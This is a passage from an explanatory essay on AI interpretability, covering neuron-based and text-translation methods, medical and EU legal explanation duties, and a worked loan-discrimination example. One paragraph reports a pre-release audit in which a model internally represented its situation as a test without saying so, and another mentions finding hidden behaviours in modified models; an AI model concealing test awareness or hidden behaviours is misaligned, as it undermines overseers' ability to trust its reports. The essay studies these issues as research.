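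Neurons have an advantage over features from a second model because they are part of the network's own calculation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the network's running state. Steerling's concepts work similarly, except that the named ones had labels before training began. An ordinary neuron can therefore meet the nativeness condition too, although later layers transform what it adds, so its effect on the final score is not a simple term in a sum.

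Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. This is useful for finding faults, but a list of what every neuron does would still not be a readable account of the model. Like the 1,024-leaf decision tree, but on a much larger scale, it would have clear parts that nobody could hold in mind together.

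### Translating activity into text

A different approach turns internal activity directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes a set of activations in ordinary text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction.

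The reconstruction is a kind of completeness test, because a description has to contain a lot of information about the activations to score well. However, the second copy extracts that information, and it might use details of wording that mean nothing to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They also used other methods to check the examples they report.

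Some of these examples come from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output. An explanation based only on written reasoning would have left this out.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. If someone asks a model for the capital of the country where a certain river rises, the lens might show the country's name before the model produces the capital. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It works mostly by discarding parts of the data that gave poor readings, and they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

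These methods have changed what the large laboratories are trying to do. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but that this has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar move by their team at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific safety problems. Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding whole networks, but the evidence so far is mostly about what individual neurons do.

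### Which questions have faithful answers

As with other opaque models, the most dependable answers are about whether a given fact changed the outcome. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the bank would have to run each version of an application many times. Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 35 of 100 after the bank deletes her two late payments. The bank can truthfully tell her that the late payments made a refusal much more likely. This test doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning, but it doesn't show how the model used the late payments.

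With access to the weights, an auditor can also measure what one component contributed. In Steerling, the measurement is exact for the concepts in the final sum. In an ordinary model, she can switch off a neuron and see how the scores change. In both cases, the measurement can be faithful even if the component's label is wrong, so she would have to test the label separately.

Showing that a model used a piece of information is harder than showing that the information was present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the text implied it. Finding that the bank's model represents the applicant's gender would be a reason to investigate, but the model might not use it in the decision. To find out, the auditor could change the details that reveal gender, keep the finances the same and compare the refusals.

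The origin of an output can be traced only in part. Steerling can search 11 billion passages of training text for those most similar to what it has just written. Madsen and colleagues state that this shows which passages are similar to the output, not which ones caused it. The search also uses passage representations from a different model, which requires a learned translation between the two models, so the measured similarity does not depend only on Steerling's own representations.

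No current method gives a complete, readable account of why a large language model wrote a given decision, or confirms that its written reasoning left out nothing important. Current methods also cannot rule out that a hidden influence affects decisions on some applications, because an auditor can test only a sample of all possible applications.

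## How domain and purpose change the verdict

Few people need a complete account of a model, so how much its absence matters depends on what they want the explanation for. Markus and colleagues distinguish three purposes in health care:

- **Checking other properties.** People want to know whether a model is fair, robust or lawful, and accuracy scores do not measure all of this.
- **Managing social interaction.** Doctors have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients, and the law may give patients a right to an explanation.
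- **Discovery.** Researchers want to learn something from the model, for example to develop a drug or design a clinical trial.

Markus and colleagues put fidelity first when an explanation is meant for checking or discovery, because people then need to find out how the model really works. They therefore recommend surrogate models, which they rate as complete. When the purpose is social interaction, they put interpretability first, because people also adapt explanations to their listeners in ordinary life. For this purpose they prefer feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals, which are more compact.

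This advice is too general for checking a model. Someone looking for unknown faults needs an explanation that covers the whole model, but someone who suspects one input can test it by changing that input alone, as the analyst did with the postcodes.

The same method can also carry different risks for different purposes. Markus and colleagues describe a study in which LIME showed that a model for diagnosing early puberty relied on the hormones that doctors use. In another study, researchers used LIME to look for gene variants that raise or lower the risk of autism. Doctors know which hormones matter, so they would notice a strange explanation of the puberty model, but a wrong explanation that matched their expectations could falsely reassure them. The autism researchers had no expected answer to compare with, so they could treat LIME's list only as hypotheses to test.

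### What doctors check and what patients are owed

Markus and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians wanted to see which features a model used so that they could judge whether those features were appropriate. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of diabetes at 62%, compared with an average of 30%. The SHAP values are +14 percentage points for her weight, +8 for her blood sugar and +10 for the clinic she attends. Her doctor knows that a clinic does not cause diabetes. Perhaps this one treats sicker people, and the model has learned to associate it with diabetes. The doctor can rely less on the estimate and report the problem.

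The patient might instead hear that the model would have put her risk at 49% if she weighed 15 kilograms less. Markus and colleagues consider counterfactuals easy to discuss with patients because doctors already talk in a similar way, for example when they tell someone that a body mass index above 30 counts as obese. But a doctor who saw only this counterfactual would not learn that the model had used the clinic to estimate the patient's risk.

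Both explanations can be faithful, but neither serves the other's purpose well. The patient would have to understand that the SHAP values compare her with an average patient. One of those values also reflects the fact that she attends this clinic, which may correctly explain the model's estimate but does not justify a prescription.

A justification has to support the doctor's decision, so it needs medical grounds as well as a true account of the model's role. The doctor can reasonably leave out the clinic if she discounted it before deciding, but not if the prescription depended on it, because that would mislead the patient. She should also avoid presenting the counterfactual as a promise, because the patient's actual risk might fall by more or less than 13 points.

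### What EU law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that indicated very good credit and told her that it gave certain data about her equal weight. It said that trade secrets protected it from having to tell her more.

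A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the firm should disclose. It included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the explanation.

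In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm must explain to the person it assessed the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that she can understand which of her data the firm used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the firm from this duty. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

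Such an account is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Markus and colleagues rate as incomplete. The judgment therefore requires neither an interpretable model nor enough information to compute the output. An interpretable model would not guarantee compliance either, since a printout of the pneumonia model's 56 terms probably would not satisfy the Court. The bank's three-input score, explained in a few plain sentences, probably would.

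The judgment requires the explanation to be true. If the firm's real assessment differed from the reassuring score it sent, the firm has to explain the difference. Markus and colleagues listed the GDPR's right to an explanation under social interaction, where they let readability outweigh fidelity. But the judgment's words "actually applied" leave little room for an explanation that is readable but wrong.

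A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can then check the explanation, although the customer may have to rely on its judgment.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, covers people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness. Whoever uses the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

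Article 86 does not require an interpretable model either. The bank could explain the network's role by telling the applicant that a loan officer made the decision but normally follows the network's recommendation. The phrase "main elements" also implies that the explanation can leave things out. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 matters most where a person decides with an AI system's help.

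In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that Article 86 should be read in light of the Court's judgment. It wants explanations to help people recognise possible breaches of the law, such as a lack of human oversight, so they can complain to the authorities. BEUC also quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what a person needs to see depends on their other rights. For example, someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision-maker used.

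The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. The Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, kept that general date. It postponed three sections of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this wording it has applied since August.

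The Article 86 right may be hard to use before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that its system does not yet count as one. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Another provision exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed sections apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exclude an old loan model from Article 86 for years. This exemption does not affect the GDPR right, which the applicant can already use against a fully automated refusal.

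### What physicists require

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* calls a model explainable if people can connect what they have understood of its workings to existing knowledge in the field. Physicists may ask for this connection, though neither Markus and colleagues nor the Court requires it. A person who can follow every step of a model may still be unable to make the connection.

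Kepler's third law of planetary motion illustrates the difference. For planets orbiting the Sun, it gives

orbital period in years = (distance from the Sun)^1.5

where the distance is a multiple of the Earth's. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 1.524^1.5, or about 1.88 Earth years, which is correct. Kepler found the rule in observations and published it in 1619. Anyone could calculate with it, but nobody could derive the exponent from a deeper theory until Newton did so from his law of gravity in 1687. In the sense used in physics, the formula was interpretable in 1619 and became explainable later, although it had not changed. Under the either-route definition, it would have counted as explainable from the start.

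The physics review gives the example of an image network, where researchers can inspect the patterns that a layer detects and still not know which physical features those patterns correspond to.

The review also holds that a model generally has to be interpretable to be explainable, because people have to identify a component or behaviour of the model before they can relate it to theory. This resembles Rudin's view, but the review accepts partial interpretation and post-hoc methods. For example, some calculations of the strong nuclear force involve integrals that are almost impossible to follow. Physicists can still identify how the result depends on the strength of the force, and this partial interpretation makes the calculation explainable.

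Scientific purposes also differ in what they require. The review considers both properties necessary for a discovery, because scientists need to check the result and relate it to what they already know. For reproducible work, interpretability matters most, because other researchers have to follow and repair the procedure. The other property matters most when physicists train a network to imitate a slow but well-understood simulation. They can use an opaque network as long as they know from the physics where it is reliable and where it fails.

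An economist could apply the same standard to the bank's formula and ask why each thousand of debt should subtract two points. The formula does not contain the answer, and the rejected applicant does not need that answer to work out how much debt to repay.

### Four people and one loan system

Suppose the bank uses its neural network, which treats men and women differently. For people with the applicant's income and payment record, it approves women with debts of up to 10,000 and men with debts of up to 12,000. Nobody at the bank knows this. The bank writes to the applicant, who owes 15,000, and truthfully tells her that it would have approved her with a debt of 10,000.

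| User | Question | Explanation that answers it | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would get me the loan? | The counterfactual about a debt of 10,000 | She repays 5,000, reapplies and gets the loan |
| Loan officer | Should I accept this refusal or override it? | The facts that counted most, to compare with what the officer knows about the applicant | The officer corrects more wrong refusals without reversing more right ones |
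| Auditor | Does the bank treat men and women with the same finances differently? | The decisions on many pairs of applications that differ only in sex | The pattern holds for new pairs |
| Developer | What causes the difference, and how can I remove it? | An account of the inputs and internal steps responsible | After the repair, the difference disappears on new applications and accuracy does not suffer |

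These tests concern what each person can do with an explanation. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes defining understanding in terms of human abilities.

The bank's letter passes the applicant's test but is almost useless to the auditor, who could read a thousand such letters, all true, and find only debts, incomes and late payments. To find out whether the network treats women differently, she would have to compare letters to men and women with the same finances, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If she submits 1,000 pairs with debts between 9,000 and 13,000, and the network refuses only the woman in 400 of them and only the man in none, she has shown that it discriminates against women. The developer still doesn't know how the network produces the difference.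 If he deletes the applicant's sex from the data, the network may infer it from other data.

The loan officer's test may be the hardest to pass. In the studies Haag combined, people made only slightly better decisions when advice came with an explanation than when the same advice came without one. An officer who learns that debt counted most still needs information missing from the network's input to improve on its decision, for instance that the applicant is about to sell a car and repay the loan on it.

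A single user can also have two purposes, such as getting a loan and challenging its refusal. If the applicant owed 11,000, the bank could truthfully tell her to repay 1,000. The advice would get her the loan, but it wouldn't reveal her best ground for complaint, which is that a man with the same finances would have been approved. The Court's requirement that she can understand which of her data the firm used would help if sex were one of the network's inputs, but much less if the network inferred her sex from her purchases.

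The three-input formula would make all this easier. The applicant could calculate her options, the officer could see the points for each fact, the auditor could see that sex is not an input, and the developer could change a weight directly. An interpretable model saves the bank from having to produce and verify a separate explanation for each question. The auditor would still need data on real applicants to find out whether a rule about income or debt excludes more women than men.

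### Explanation as a means to an end

The four users want a loan, a correct decision, a fair bank and a working model, respectively, and the explanation is only a means to those goals. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge distinguishes the immediate aim of explaining some aspect of a model from the ultimate aims that the explanation serves.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turns this idea into a way of choosing methods. He starts from means-end epistemology, which holds that people should choose different ways of gaining knowledge for different goals. In his account, the suitable method of explanation (the instrument) depends on what needs explaining (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder) and why (the goal). For an applicant who wants to know how to reverse a refusal, the instrument might be a counterfactual.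 For an auditor checking whether the bank discriminates, it might be a set of matched applications.

On this account, whether SHAP is a good method depends on the other three elements. Once someone has specified them, they can criticise a developer for choosing SHAP where those elements require a different method. Like Nyrup and Robinson's framework, the account does not determine which goals deserve priority.

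The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and questions whether people need an explanation at all. Her argument has three main steps:

1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish that a technical feature provides it.
2. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified reliance on a model's outputs or protection from discrimination.
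3. They can often achieve those aims in other ways, so treating a lack of interpretability as the problem makes them overlook solutions.

A hospital can justify relying on a model by testing it on new patients, and a bank can check for discrimination by examining its model's training data and decisions. Anyone who insists on reading the model first is mistaking one possible way to reach these goals for the goal itself.

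Markus and colleagues accept much of this, although they wrote a definition of explainability. They state that a model can be fair, robust or private without being explainable, and that an explanation cannot guarantee any of these properties, which researchers can measure directly. Researchers can also report data quality and test the model on patients from other hospitals, which common data formats have made easier. Regulators could control AI systems much as they control drugs. Explanations take time to design and use, and Markus and colleagues think they may not be worth the effort once a model has been shown to work well or if little depends on it. They add that in health care the stakes can be high, and adequate testing before use may be difficult.

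Testing can miss faults that testers don't think to look for. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because the pattern was real in the hospitals' records. Testing and explaining also overlap. When the auditor's test shows that changing only an applicant's sex changes the decision, she learns a true and understandable fact about how the network behaves. Her result counts as an explanation under a version of the either-route definition that requires only an answer to one question.

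The main objection to relying on tests is that they don't help the person who receives the decision. Suppose the bank shows that 95% of its refusals are correct. A refused applicant still can't tell whether hers is among the other 5%, and she has no argument to put to the bank. Suppose also that she had repaid 5,000 of a 15,000 debt, but the bank's records still showed 15,000. The three-input formula would have approved her at her true debt. No test of the formula would reveal the error, because the formula worked correctly on a wrong number. But if the bank tells her it refused her because she owes 15,000, she can object at once.

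The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the right to an explanation exists to help them do this, because they cannot fully do so without understanding the reasons for the decision. BEUC makes the same argument about the right to complain under the AI Act.

The applicant may need an explanation as well as a copy of her data, which the GDPR gives her separately. The copy would be enough if the bank held three facts about her, but if it held 300, she could find several small errors without knowing which had affected the decision. A copy would also not help her object to a rule. She may accept that she owes 15,000 but think it unfair to count a debt that she only guaranteed for her brother, and she can't object to that unless she knows the bank counted it.

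Krishnan could accept this, because contesting a decision is also an end, and in this case an explanation is a good means to it. The bank can explain a refusal without an interpretable model by telling the applicant truthfully which facts led to it and what would have changed it.
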